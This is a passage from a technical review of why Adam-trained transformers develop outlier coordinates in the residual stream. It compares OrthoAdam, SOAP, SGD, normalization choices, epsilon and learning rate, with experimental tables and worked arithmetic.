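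For example, suppose four weights have the gradient (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Adam's first step moves all four by the learning rate $\alpha$. One possible rotation turns this gradient into (5.15, 4.95, 4.95, 4.95). Adam's step in the rotated coordinates is then $\alpha(1, 1, 1, 1)$, which is $\alpha(2, 0, 0, 0)$ in the original coordinates. Both steps have length $2\alpha$, but OrthoAdam moves only the weight with the large gradient.

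The example also shows a weakness of the test. A random rotation mixes many weights into each new coordinate, so the new coordinates tend to have similar average squared gradients. When Zhang and colleagues rotated all the parameters of a GPT-2 model together, Adam's second moments became more concentrated around a common value. OrthoAdam still adapts its step sizes to the size of recent gradients, but it probably varies them less between coordinates than Adam does. If the outliers disappear, this could be part of the reason.

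### The first token and the others

Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and one Llama-2-style model with 130 million. All used a single normalization gain, and some also used the modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing. The table shows kurtosis, averaged over layers, for three of the models.

| Model | Optimizer | Softmax | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
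|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 130M | Adam | Ordinary | 22.9 | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| GPT-2 style, 130M | Adam | Changed | 22.7 | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| GPT-2 style, 130M | OrthoAdam | Ordinary | 23.1 | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| GPT-2 style, 130M | OrthoAdam | Changed | 22.8 | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| GPT-2 style, 1.4B | Adam | Ordinary | 13.4 | 1,656.5 | 351.9 |
| GPT-2 style, 1.4B | OrthoAdam | Changed | 13.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
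| Llama-2 style, 130M | Adam | Ordinary | 17.4 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Llama-2 style, 130M | Adam | Changed | 17.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| Llama-2 style, 130M | OrthoAdam | Ordinary | 17.4 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Llama-2 style, 130M | OrthoAdam | Changed | 17.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

At 1.4 billion parameters, using OrthoAdam with the changed softmax reduced kurtosis outside the first token from about 352 to 3.0, the value for random directions. Perplexity was no worse. The model was also much easier to compress. Rounding its weights to 4 bits raised perplexity from 13.3 to 13.6, compared with an increase from 13.4 to about 3,578 for the ordinary model.

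In the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models, OrthoAdam alone removed most of the excess kurtosis outside the first token, and the changed softmax alone removed none. At the first token, the changed softmax alone reduced kurtosis to roughly the level of the other tokens, but only the two changes together brought it down to 10. The 60-million-parameter models showed the same pattern. Kaul and colleagues describe outliers and attention to the first token as unrelated. That fits the results for most tokens but not for the first one, where both changes were needed.

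The Llama-style results seem to contradict this, because OrthoAdam alone had almost no effect. But its results are suspiciously close to Adam's. The largest absolute values outside the first token averaged 1,629.1 with OrthoAdam and 1,627.4 with Adam, and the first token received the most attention in 10.3% and 10.5% of cases, respectively. Separate training runs with different optimizers would rarely agree so closely, so the rotation may have been switched off by mistake in the OrthoAdam run. Kaul and colleagues also write that each of their two changes greatly reduced outliers, which is inconsistent with these results. If the results are correct, OrthoAdam has no effect on Llama-style models until something else removes the attention sinks.

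Even with both changes, the two smaller GPT-2 models ended with kurtosis of about 7 to 10, mostly because of a rise in the last layers that Kaul and colleagues don't explain. A 130-million-parameter model had a kurtosis of only 3.0 after 40,000 steps, an eighth as many. Some weaker influence therefore seems to slowly favour the coordinate axes even when Adam doesn't use them.

### Where OrthoAdam fails

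The shorter runs also tested OrthoAdam with other kinds of normalization. All used models with 130 million parameters and the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps.

| Normalization | Softmax | Kurtosis with Adam | Kurtosis with OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, single gain | Changed | 140.0 | 3.0 |
| RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | Changed | 230.4 | 380.9 |
| LayerNorm | Changed | 244.7 | 188.4 |
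| RMSNorm, single gain | Ordinary | Not tested | 323.0 |

The first row is the cleanest evidence that Adam's axes matter, because the two runs differ only in the optimizer's axes and reached almost the same perplexity (26.6 with Adam and 26.8 with OrthoAdam). The largest absolute value fell from 432 with Adam to 43.5 with OrthoAdam, and SGD's largest values were lower still. A random rotation of the same vectors would give about 43.5, so OrthoAdam may still produce long vectors and only prevent them from lining up with coordinates, although the arbitrary scale of the stream makes this uncertain.

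Outliers can form without coordinate-wise steps along the standard axes, as the middle rows show. These models had a separate gain for each coordinate. With RMSNorm, kurtosis was higher under OrthoAdam than under Adam. With LayerNorm, it was lower under OrthoAdam but still far above 3. OrthoAdam can rotate the gradient for these gains, but the model still multiplies each coordinate by its own gain, so the standard axes remain special during training. Most current models have separate gains, so changing only the optimizer's axes might not prevent outliers in them.

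The failure with the ordinary softmax probably comes from the first token. In the longer run with this combination, kurtosis was 446 at the first token and 20 at the others, which would average to about 22 over 256 tokens. The single figure for the shorter run, 323, is so much higher that either it was calculated with extra weight on the first token or the model must have behaved very differently.

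A high value at the first token is still puzzling. Softmax may explain why the first token's vector becomes long, but it treats all the stream's axes alike and can't explain why the vector lines up with a coordinate. In theory, a fully random $Q$ should prevent this alignment. Suppose a rotation of the stream acts on a weight matrix's entries through an orthogonal matrix $T$. A run that starts from $T\theta_0$ and uses $QT^\top$ in place of $Q$ has the rotated gradient

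$$(QT^\top)(Tg_t) = Qg_t,$$

so it takes the same steps as the original run, only rotated by $T$. If every rotation is equally likely, $QT^\top$ is as likely as $Q$. When the initial weights are also independent normal values with equal variance, no direction in the stream is favoured, and kurtosis should be about 3 with either softmax.

Something in the experiment must therefore have kept a link to the standard axes. It could be the rotation $Q$ itself. A 768 by 768 weight matrix has 589,824 entries, so a full rotation of them would need about 350 billion numbers, far more than the eight 32-gigabyte graphics cards used for training could hold. The actual rotations presumably had a simpler structure and may have left part of the original axes in place. Rounding could also have kept the link. In either case, the ordinary softmax would make a small remaining preference for the standard axes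 much more visible by making the first token's vector very long.

### Learned rotations: SOAP and rotated AdaFactor

SOAP replaces OrthoAdam's random rotations with rotations computed from the gradients. For a weight matrix with gradient $G$, it keeps running averages of $GG^\top$ and $G^\top G$, as the optimizer Shampoo does. The eigenvectors of these averages form two orthogonal matrices, $Q_L$ and $Q_R$. SOAP rotates the gradient to $Q_L^\top G\,Q_R$, computes Adam's step entry by entry in those coordinates, and rotates the step back. It recomputes the eigenvectors only periodically to save computation.

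He and colleagues explain that Shampoo is equivalent to running AdaFactor in these rotated coordinates. SOAP builds on this equivalence by replacing AdaFactor with Adam.

SOAP avoids the main weakness of the OrthoAdam test, which is that random rotations make the average squared gradients more alike. The eigenvectors SOAP uses as axes make the average squared gradients of a matrix's rows, or of its columns, as unequal as any perpendicular axes can, so SOAP can give different coordinates very different step sizes. If it still removes outliers, a lack of variation in step sizes can't be the reason.

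The symmetry argument also implies that SOAP should remove them. Rotating the residual stream rotates the eigenvectors along with the gradient, so the gradient's coordinates in SOAP's axes stay the same. Unless eigenvalues are tied, the axes in which the model stores its weights therefore don't affect SOAP's steps.

He et al. first compared AdamW with SOAP, and ordinary AdaFactor with its rotated version, on Pre-Norm transformers with 130 million parameters. The models learned to predict code, and their normalization had no trainable gains. Both rotated optimizers greatly reduced outliers. The result held with other batch sizes and learning-rate schedules. Since rotation helped both Adam and AdaFactor, its benefit doesn't seem to depend on the details of how Adam computes its second moments.

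They then trained 125-million-parameter models with three architectures on books and Wikipedia. Kurtosis here is their measure based on root-mean-square values, averaged over layers at the end of training. The AdamW and SOAP runs in the table used the same peak learning rate and epsilon.

| Architecture | Kurtosis, AdamW | Kurtosis, SOAP | Perplexity, AdamW | Perplexity, SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
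| Standard, with LayerNorm before each block (Pre-LN) | 61.4 | 5.1 | 15.40 | 14.80 |
| Pre-LN with gates that can switch attention off | 28.8 | 16.7 | 14.99 | 14.65 |
| No LayerNorm, with smaller additions to the stream | 12.0 | 1.2 | 14.96 | 14.71 |

SOAP reduced the standard model's kurtosis by more than 90% and improved its predictions, so undertraining can't explain the lower kurtosis. Rounding the weights and activations to 8 bits raised the model's perplexity to 59.0 when it was trained with AdamW, but only to 16.43 when it was trained with SOAP.

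On this measure, a stream without preferred axes scores between about 1, if the tokens' vectors vary independently, and about 3, if they all point in nearly the same random direction. The standard model's 5.1 is slightly above that range, so some alignment probably remained. The reduction was much smaller with gated attention. He and colleagues give no specific reason for this difference.

The success with LayerNorm is hard to reconcile with OrthoAdam's failure. The two studies use different measures of kurtosis, but the measures agree closely for a coordinate that is large at every token. The learned rotations may do more than OrthoAdam's to break the link with the standard axes, or differences in data and training settings may explain the results. A direct comparison would require training the same model with Adam, OrthoAdam and SOAP.

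### Whether rotation slows Adam down

OrthoAdam does not seem to reduce performance, and Elhage and colleagues also saw no drop in performance from rotations in the residual stream. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that random rotations make Adam train transformers more slowly. Much of this conflict arises because the experiments mixed different sets of weights together.

Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of rotation on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. The broadest rotation mixed weights from the whole network and made training take 16% longer. A narrower one mixed weights only within each layer, with the query, key and value matrices counted as separate layers. Of the other two, one mixed only the weights leaving a single neuron, and the other mixed only the weights entering a single neuron. The slowdown shrank as the rotations became narrower, and mixing the weights entering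 a single neuron slightly improved training. The same ordering held in a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, where the broadest rotation made training 96% slower. None of the rotations had much effect on ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

These rotations shuffled the weights and mixed them in blocks of 768, because a full random rotation of millions of weights would have been too large to compute. Increasing the block size further did not change the result. SGD trained equally well with and without the broadest rotation, so rounding errors in the rotation don't explain Adam's slowdown.

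Xie and colleagues also mixed weights from the whole network. In their GPT-2 experiment, rotated Adam learned more slowly than AdaSGD, which uses one adaptive step size for all weights. Losing variation in step sizes across weights therefore can't fully explain rotated Adam's slowdown.

OrthoAdam gives each weight matrix its own rotation, so the closest comparison is with the rotation within layers. Zhang and colleagues found that this degrades training, though less than rotating the whole network does. Kaul and colleagues' results are compatible with a small degradation. In eight of their nine pairs of runs that differ only in whether they used Adam or OrthoAdam, perplexity was 0.1 to 0.5 higher with OrthoAdam. The only tie was the suspicious pair of Llama runs. Their two largest models can't be used to isolate OrthoAdam's effect, because the softmax was changed as well, and that change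 alone lowered perplexity by 0.2 to 0.3 in smaller models.

The two papers also measure the effect differently, one as a slowdown in training and the other as a change in final perplexity. A 16% slowdown has only a small effect on final perplexity. Training Kaul and colleagues' model with Adam for eight times as long lowered its perplexity from 26.6 to 22.7. If each doubling of training reduces the loss by the same amount, a 16% slowdown would add only about 0.3 to perplexity in the shorter run. OrthoAdam added 0.2, which corresponds to a slowdown of roughly 10%. This is a crude estimate, since the figures are rounded and come from single runs, but it suggests that the two results are consistent in size.

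The effect also depends on which weights are rotated. When Zhang and colleagues rotated one type of layer at a time, rotating the embeddings did the most harm, but only if the rotation mixed different tokens. Rotating the numbers within each token's embedding had no noticeable effect. They suspect this is because some tokens occur more often than others. Adam can normally take larger steps for rare tokens than for common ones, relative to their gradients, but it can't do this when a rotation mixes the two.

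The stream's preferred axes can be removed without mixing tokens. Rotating the stream side of the embedding matrix mixes only the numbers within each token's vector. Rotating the stream side of a matrix that reads from the stream mixes the weights entering each neuron. Zhang and colleagues found both rotations harmless overall, although the value matrices in attention did somewhat worse. Rotating the stream side of a matrix that writes to the stream mixes the weights leaving each neuron, which was modestly harmful. These effects were small, which may be why Elhage and colleagues could give every read and write its own rotation without a measurable loss.

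Adam's speed therefore depends on the axes it uses, but apparently not much on the axes of the residual stream. Xie and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on the Hessian, the table of how strongly the gradient for each weight changes when another weight moves. They proved a convergence bound for a version of Adam without momentum, and the bound gets worse as the sum of the absolute values of the Hessian's entries grows. In their test problem with 1,000 weights, progressively larger rotations raised this sum from 0.012 to 2.6 per weight, and Adam's final loss rose at each stage. Zhang and colleagues found the same relationship when they rotated a whole GPT-2 model. But the sum also rose when they mixed the weights entering each neuron, which slightly improved training, so it doesn't fully predict Adam's speed.

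The standard axes aren't the best ones for Adam either. Zhang and colleagues made it learn faster by recomputing the axes from each layer's gradient every few hundred steps. *SOAP* (Vyas et al., 2025) reports over 40% fewer steps and over 35% less training time than AdamW for language models with 360 million and 660 million parameters, trained with large batches. *ARO* treats the rotation as a separate component that can wrap around any optimizer.

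## How per-parameter step sizes can enlarge a single coordinate

A few coordinates of the residual stream become far larger than the rest under Adam but not under SGD, even though Adam makes step sizes more equal across weights than SGD does.

A single coordinate probably grows large because Adam's steps on its weights keep pointing the same way, so those weights travel farther than others that take steps of equal size. This can happen even when their gradients are tiny. Researchers have measured parts of this mechanism, mostly in coordinates that were already large. The rest is inference from Adam's update rule.

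### Adam as a form of sign descent

Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, show that without their running averages and epsilon, RMSProp and Adam reduce to sign descent, in which every weight moves by exactly the learning rate. With the averages restored, *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026) writes the step, in units of the learning rate, as

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt v} = \mathrm{sign}(m)\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(v-m^2)/m^2}}.$$

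Because $v-m^2$ estimates the variance of the gradient, the fraction is close to 1 when the gradient is steady and close to 0 when it is mostly noise. If the noise has a standard deviation $r$ times the size of the average gradient, the fraction is about $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. Balles and Hennig (2017) show in *Dissecting Adam* that this is close to the best damping for a sign step when the noise is normally distributed.

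Adam most resembles sign descent when there is little gradient noise. Kunstner and colleagues trained language models with batches of increasing size, up to the whole dataset. With the whole dataset, sign descent with momentum closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam. With small batches it could do worse than plain SGD, because it takes a full step even when the sign is nearly random. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) compares Adam with two variants based on the same decomposition and concludes that the sign matters more to Adam's performance than the separate damping of each weight. These experiments support treating Adam as roughly a sign method, though they tested how well the optimizers train, not whether they produce outliers.

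### A tiny but steady gradient

Suppose that a weight has a steady gradient of 0.000001 for 1,000 steps. With Adam's default settings, each step has length

$$0.001\times\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-6}+10^{-8}}\approx 0.00099,$$

so the weight moves by 0.99. SGD with a learning rate of 0.2 moves it by only 0.0002, or about 0.002 with a momentum of 0.9. GPT-2's initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. Adam therefore moves this weight by about fifty times its typical starting size, while SGD leaves it almost where it was.

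The table compares this weight with three others over the same 1,000 steps, using SGD without momentum. The noise varies independently from step to step.

| Gradient | Distance with SGD | Distance with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Steady 0.001 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Steady 0.000001 | 0.0002 | 0.99 |
| Average 0.000001, noise 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |
| Average zero, noise 0.001 | 0.006, in a random direction | 0.03, in a random direction |

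The weight with the tiny steady gradient moves much less than the weight with pure noise under SGD, but about thirty times as far under Adam. This ratio would grow with time, because steady movement is proportional to the number of steps and random movement to its square root. After 10,000 steps under Adam, the weight with the steady gradient would have moved 9.9 and the weight with pure noise 0.1.

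A higher learning rate wouldn't make SGD behave the same way. To move the weight by 0.99, SGD would need a learning rate of nearly 1,000, which is far too large for weights with ordinary gradients. *SoftSignSGD(S3)* (2025) describes this trade-off in transformers, where SGD needs a small learning rate to avoid diverging on large gradients, so weights with small gradients hardly change.

The arithmetic is exact, but real gradients change as the weights move, and few stay steady for thousands of steps. The example therefore shows that Adam can enlarge a single coordinate, but not how often this happens.

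### From a row of weights to a coordinate

Each attention and MLP block writes to coordinate 7 of the stream through row 7 of its output matrix. If the row is $w$ and the block's inner vector is $h$, the block adds $w\cdot h$ to the coordinate. By the chain rule, one token's contribution to the gradient for the weight $w_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_7}\,h_i,$$

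where $L$ is the loss and $x_7$ is the value of the coordinate after the block has written to it.

The gradients of all the weights in the row share the factor $\partial L/\partial x_7$. If the loss depends only weakly on coordinate 7, this factor is small, which makes all those gradients small. Adam's division largely cancels the factor, so a coordinate that hardly matters to the loss can receive updates as large as those of an important one if its gradients keep the same signs from step to step.

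Small changes to a row can add up to a large change in the coordinate. Suppose the inner vector has 3,072 entries with magnitude 0.1, and Adam moves each weight in the row by 0.001 in the direction that raises the coordinate. The block's contribution then rises by 0.001 × 0.1 × 3,072 ≈ 0.3 in a single step, and twelve such blocks would add about 3.7. If the weights moved in random directions instead, the typical change from one block would be about 0.006.

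This requires inner vectors that are similar from one batch to the next, as they often are at the first token. Language models usually let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text. If every text starts with the same marker, the first token's inner vectors change only as the weights change. Outlier dimensions are large at most tokens, so for them the push would have to come from something that most tokens share.

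Kaul and colleagues provide evidence for the link between rows and coordinates. In their models, the largest weights were ones that act on the outlier coordinates, such as the output rows that write to them. They infer that Adam must have given those weights larger updates than others, but updates of ordinary size that kept the same sign would have produced the same large weights.

In *S²D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) trace outliers to the singular components of MLP weight matrices in three image models, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, listed in order of increasing training. In layer 9 of SigLIP2, the three largest components supplied 99% of the absolute contributions to the largest activation, compared with 19% in CLIP. An unusually long row would produce a dominant component, but so would growth along a direction unrelated to the coordinates. A large singular value also isn't enough to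 explain the outliers, because SigLIP's layer 9 had a largest singular value of 7.59, close to SigLIP2's 8.19, yet its top three components supplied only 14%. Chavan and colleagues attribute the outliers to AdamW's per-parameter scaling, but this comparison doesn't vary the optimizer, so it doesn't test that explanation.

### Why the axes matter

The same reasoning suggests why running Adam in rotated coordinates removes outliers. Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 0.000001, while another has a gradient that alternates between 0.0001 and −0.0001. In the original axes, Adam moves the first weight by nearly the full learning rate at every step. After a 45-degree rotation, each new coordinate mixes the two gradients. The alternating part now dominates both second moments, so movement along the first weight's original axis is about seventy times slower. With a learning rate of 0.001,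 the weight would move by 0.014 over 1,000 steps instead of 0.99.

SOAP doesn't rotate at random, so its learned axes could isolate a weak but steady direction. A large component could then still grow in the stream, but it would have no reason to line up with a coordinate. Measurements by He and colleagues fit this prediction. They use an identity for $n$ tokens with $d$ coordinates each, scaled so that the average squared value is 1:

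$$n^2 d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i\neq j}\left(X^\top X\right)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}\left(x_\alpha\cdot x_\beta\right)^2.$$

Here $x_\alpha$ is the vector of token $\alpha$, and Kurt is the paper's measure of kurtosis, based on root-mean-square values. The right side is large when the tokens' vectors resemble each other. The left side splits this similarity into kurtosis and correlations between different coordinates. For example, if every token has the same vector, kurtosis is $d$ when that vector lies along one coordinate and 1 when it is spread evenly over all of them, in which case the correlations make up the difference.

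In 130-million-parameter models, SOAP and rotated AdaFactor produced token vectors that were even more alike than those from ordinary Adam and AdaFactor. But almost all of the similarity appeared as correlations between coordinates, and kurtosis stayed low. A strong shared component can evidently develop without coordinate-wise steps along the standard axes, though those steps seem to matter for concentrating it in a few coordinates.

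### How normalization reduces the cost of growth

In a Pre-Norm model, doubling a token's whole vector doesn't change what the next block receives. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) argues that a single coordinate can likewise grow very large without much effect on the next block's computation.

RMSNorm limits how large a single coordinate can become, but it also shrinks the other coordinates as that one grows. Take a vector of 1,000 coordinates in which one is 30 and the others are about 1. After RMSNorm with a gain of 1, the large coordinate is about 22 and the others are about 0.73. If the large coordinate grows to 300, its normalized value rises only to about 31, but the others fall to about 0.1.

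This loss would matter little at a first token, which has little content to preserve, but it would do more harm at an ordinary token unless later weights or gains made up for it. The argument therefore fits massive activations better than outlier dimensions. The gains do seem to compensate somewhat. In one layer of a 51-million-parameter model that McClendon and colleagues trained, the eight largest coordinates had gains of about 0.65 to 0.84, while the median gain for ordinary coordinates was about 1.25.

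Normalization also weakens the gradient on a long vector, which slows growth under SGD much more than under Adam. Guo and colleagues simulated the effect with a single number $m$, standing for the length of the first token's vector in their simplified transformer. Its gradient had magnitude

$$\frac{\log t}{\sqrt t\,m^3}$$

at step $t$. With a learning rate of 0.3, $m$ grew linearly under Adam after a warm-up period and stayed small under SGD. Starting from $m=1$, the formula implies a value of only about 6 after 10,000 SGD steps.

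Some experiments suggest that training counteracts this growth in its later stages. McClendon and colleagues doubled all the weights that write to the largest coordinate in their 51-million-parameter model, at a point when its activations were already declining. Within 300 steps, training removed 73% of the resulting excess in the first token's root mean square. When they enlarged the sixteen largest coordinates together to produce the same initial excess, training removed 71%, so the pullback depends more on the size of the whole vector than on any particular coordinate. They report that the pullback doesn't depend on weight decay, which suggests that the loss itself penalizes excessive size, at least at that stage.

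### The change in kurtosis at one training step

He and colleagues also asked how a single update changes kurtosis. Let $X$ be the activations before the update and $X+\Delta$ the activations after it. For coordinate $j$, let $a_j$ be the average of $X^2$ over tokens, $b_j$ the average of $X\Delta$, and $c_j$ the average of $\Delta^2$. The update changes $a_j$ to $a_j+2b_j+c_j$. Their kurtosis is the average of $a_j^2$ over coordinates, divided by the square of the average of $a_j$. Each coordinate's contribution to the numerator changes by

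$$(a_j+2b_j+c_j)^2-a_j^2 = \underbrace{4a_jb_j}_{\text{order }\alpha} + \underbrace{4b_j^2+2a_jc_j}_{\text{order }\alpha^2} + \underbrace{4b_jc_j}_{\text{order }\alpha^3} + \underbrace{c_j^2}_{\text{order }\alpha^4}.$$

Because $\Delta$ is roughly proportional to the learning rate $\alpha$, the linear term is first order in $\alpha$ and the quadratic term is second order. Over many steps, the effects of the linear term can cancel because its sign can vary, while those of the quadratic term accumulate because it is never negative.

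For example, suppose a coordinate is 10 at a single token and an update is equally likely to add or subtract 0.1. The linear contributions to its fourth power, 400 and −400, cancel, but the average fourth power still rises from 10,000 to about 10,006, almost entirely because of the quadratic term. For a coordinate at 1, the same update would raise that average by only about 0.06.

He and colleagues tracked these terms in 130-million-parameter models trained on code. In the standard Pre-Norm model, the accumulated quadratic term accounted for most of the rise in the numerator. This term was smaller when they lowered the learning rate, raised epsilon or used SOAP, all of which also reduced outliers. They conclude that terms beyond the leading order drive the growth in kurtosis.

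This conclusion applies only to their runs without momentum. With the usual $\beta_1=0.9$, the linear term dominated, perhaps partly because momentum spreads the effect of each gradient over several steps. If a coordinate moves from 10 to 11 in one step, the linear term accounts for 4,000 of the 4,641 added to its fourth power. If it moves in ten steps of 0.1, the linear terms account for about 4,575. The balance between the terms thus depends on how the movement is divided into steps, so the expansion is a poor guide to the movement's cause.

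A positive quadratic term doesn't guarantee higher kurtosis either, because the denominator also rises. If every coordinate received random changes of the same typical size, a heavy-tailed vector would become closer to normal and its kurtosis would fall. Kurtosis grows only if the changes are concentrated in the coordinates that are already large, and the expansion doesn't explain why they would be.

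### The force that maintains large coordinates

McClendon and colleagues measured more directly what keeps large coordinates large. For each coordinate, they collected the rows that write to it in all the attention and MLP blocks, which they call its writer rows. With $w$ for these weights and $g_w$ for their gradient, they define the maintaining force as

$$G = -\frac{\langle w, g_w\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2},$$

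where the angle brackets denote a dot product. $G$ is positive if a step against the gradient would lengthen the rows.

AdamW replaces $g_w$ with a rescaled gradient $\tilde g_w$, which gives a rescaled force $\tilde G$. If terms of order $\alpha^2$ are small enough to ignore, one step multiplies the length of the rows by about

$$1+\alpha(\tilde G-\lambda),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight decay coefficient. The rows therefore grow if $\tilde G$ exceeds $\lambda$ and shrink if it doesn't.

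They applied this to Pythia-410m, an open language model with public checkpoints from throughout training. At three checkpoints between steps 16,000 and 48,000, the raw forces were around 0.0001, about a hundredth of the model's weight decay of 0.01. If only the raw gradient opposed decay, rows with that force would lose about a quarter of their length in 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.0003.

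After rescaling, the forces on the large coordinates exceeded 0.01, while those on randomly chosen coordinates stayed near zero. Dividing by a root-mean-square gradient of less than 0.01 would raise a force of 0.0001 above the decay. But the random coordinates' gradients are divided in the same way, so rescaling alone can't explain the difference. The updates to the large coordinates must also point more consistently along their existing rows. The rows of ordinary coordinates don't necessarily shrink to zero, because random updates also lengthen a row slightly, an effect of order $\alpha^2$ that the formula leaves out.

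This is the best direct evidence that Adam's rescaling sustains large coordinates, but it does not show how they first grew, because the coordinates that ended up largest already ranked highest by about step 4,000, well before the first measurement. The rescaled forces are also approximations, computed afterwards from 200 short batches of Wikipedia text. The comparison of raw forces with a decay of 0.01 does not predict what SGD would do, since an SGD run might use a much smaller weight decay.

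McClendon and colleagues propose describing earlier growth as a balance between Adam's push and weight decay. In their 51-million-parameter model, the length of the largest coordinate's writer rows grew as the square root of the number of training steps until the coordinate neared its peak. A push inversely proportional to the coordinate's size would produce this growth, and it also agrees with how the peak changed when they varied weight decay. But random steps of constant size, opposed by weight decay, would produce both patterns too. The growth curve is therefore weaker evidence for a steady push than the forces measured in Pythia.

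The model also assumes that a coordinate's size is proportional to the length of its writer rows, but this stopped being true after the peak. In one run, the rows lengthened from 10.8 to 11.5 while the coordinate's size per unit of row length fell from 4.2 to 3.2, so the coordinate shrank even though its weights grew. McClendon and colleagues don't know why.

### Which coordinates grow, and why so few

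Which coordinates grow is presumably random, but chance doesn't explain why so few remain large. In Pythia-410m, the three largest coordinates accounted for 55% of the first token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at the end of training. Many others that were large at step 16,000 later shrank.

The maintaining force doesn't separate the coordinates that stayed large from those that shrank. McClendon and colleagues compared the ten coordinates that finished largest with coordinates that were among the top forty at step 16,000 but later lost more than 80% of their size. The rescaled forces of the two groups overlapped and were generally above the decay threshold in both. The raw gradients on their writer rows were also similar in size.

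Competition for a fixed total doesn't fit the measurements either, because the surviving coordinates gained about 2.9 times as much as the others lost. Across repeated runs of two smaller Pythia models, McClendon and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the number of surviving coordinates and how much attention the first token receives.

The balance model makes it harder to explain why a single coordinate outgrows the rest. If the push on a coordinate is inversely proportional to its size, its squared size grows by a constant amount per step, and smaller coordinates should catch up. Two coordinates that start at 1 and 2 would reach about 9.8 and 10 after each had gained 96 in squared size. McClendon and colleagues derived this rule from the largest coordinate alone and don't claim that it holds across coordinates. A complete account would need a process that widens early differences,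 and no one has yet identified one.

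## The effect of epsilon, second-moment decay, learning rate and weight decay

If Adam's per-weight scaling causes the outliers, gradually weakening that scaling should gradually shrink them. Raising epsilon weakens it most directly, and this does reduce outliers. The other three settings are harder to interpret because the learning rate and weight decay affect how far weights move under any optimizer, including SGD, and there is little evidence about $\beta_2$, the decay rate of the second moment.

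### Epsilon

Adam divides each update by $\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon$, so a weight with a steady gradient $g$ takes steps of $|g|/(|g|+\epsilon)$ times the learning rate. For a gradient of $10^{-6}$, that fraction is about 0.99 when epsilon is $10^{-8}$ and about 0.09 when it is $10^{-5}$. The table gives the fraction for other values of the gradient and epsilon.

| Steady gradient | $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ | $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ | $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ | $\epsilon=3\times10^{-4}$ |
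|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.003 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

A larger epsilon mainly slows the weights with the smallest gradients. If epsilon is much larger than every gradient, the divisor is almost the same for all weights, and Adam turns into SGD with momentum and a learning rate of $\alpha/\epsilon$. So if the outliers grow because Adam takes large steps for weights with small gradients, raising epsilon should shrink them.

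He and colleagues tested the effect of epsilon in Pre-Norm transformers with 130 million parameters, using three random seeds for each value. Kurtosis fell steadily as epsilon rose from $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$. The models learned about equally fast at every value below $3\times10^{-4}$, so slower learning doesn't explain most of the decline.

Epsilon values below $10^{-6}$ made less difference. Lowering epsilon from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-8}$ makes the steps of a weight with a gradient of $10^{-7}$ ten times as large, so kurtosis should have risen noticeably if such weights were responsible for the outliers. The weights responsible in these models probably have gradients of around $10^{-6}$ or more.

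A steady decline over several values of epsilon is better evidence than a single comparison between two optimizers, which differ in many ways. But a larger epsilon also shortens Adam's steps overall, and shorter steps might reduce outliers by themselves. A stricter test would raise the learning rate along with epsilon to keep the average step the same length.

The effect was smaller in the 125-million-parameter models that He and colleagues trained on books and Wikipedia. Raising epsilon from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ lowered the standard model's kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6 and slightly improved its perplexity, from 15.40 to 15.19. Kurtosis also fell from 28.8 to 16.0 in the model with gated attention, and from 12.0 to 6.0 in the one without LayerNorm before its blocks.

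But lower kurtosis didn't make the standard model easier to compress. After rounding to 8 bits, its perplexity was 216 with the larger epsilon and 59 with the smaller one. Both are so bad that the difference may not mean much, and the 216 figure varied widely with the text used to set the rounding range. Kurtosis averaged over layers can also hide a single layer that rounds badly.

At 7 billion parameters, the same change in epsilon had a much larger effect. A Pre-Norm model trained on 6 billion tokens reached a kurtosis of over 600 with an epsilon of $10^{-8}$ but stayed under 10 with $10^{-5}$. The model with the larger epsilon also learned much more slowly, so some of the difference could come from undertraining.

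A rough calculation suggests why the larger model was more sensitive. Training code commonly limits the length of the whole gradient to 1. A gradient of that length has a typical entry of about $9\times10^{-5}$ in a model with 130 million weights and about $1.2\times10^{-5}$ in one with 7 billion. The second value is close to the new epsilon of $10^{-5}$, which therefore shortens a typical weight's steps by about 46% in the large model, compared with about 10% in the small one. In the 7-billion-parameter run, the change affected ordinary weights as well as those with unusually small gradients, so the run is a less specific test than the sweep in small models.

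### Learning rate

The learning rate multiplies every weight's step in both SGD and Adam. Halving it halves the distance that a weight with a steady gradient travels in a given number of steps. Smaller outliers at lower learning rates would therefore be consistent with the optimizer hypothesis but would do little to distinguish it from others.

In most of the comparisons by He and colleagues, lower learning rates gave smaller outliers. This held in their 130-million-parameter models with several kinds and placements of normalization. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, cutting the peak rate from 0.001 to 0.0006 reduced kurtosis without slowing learning.

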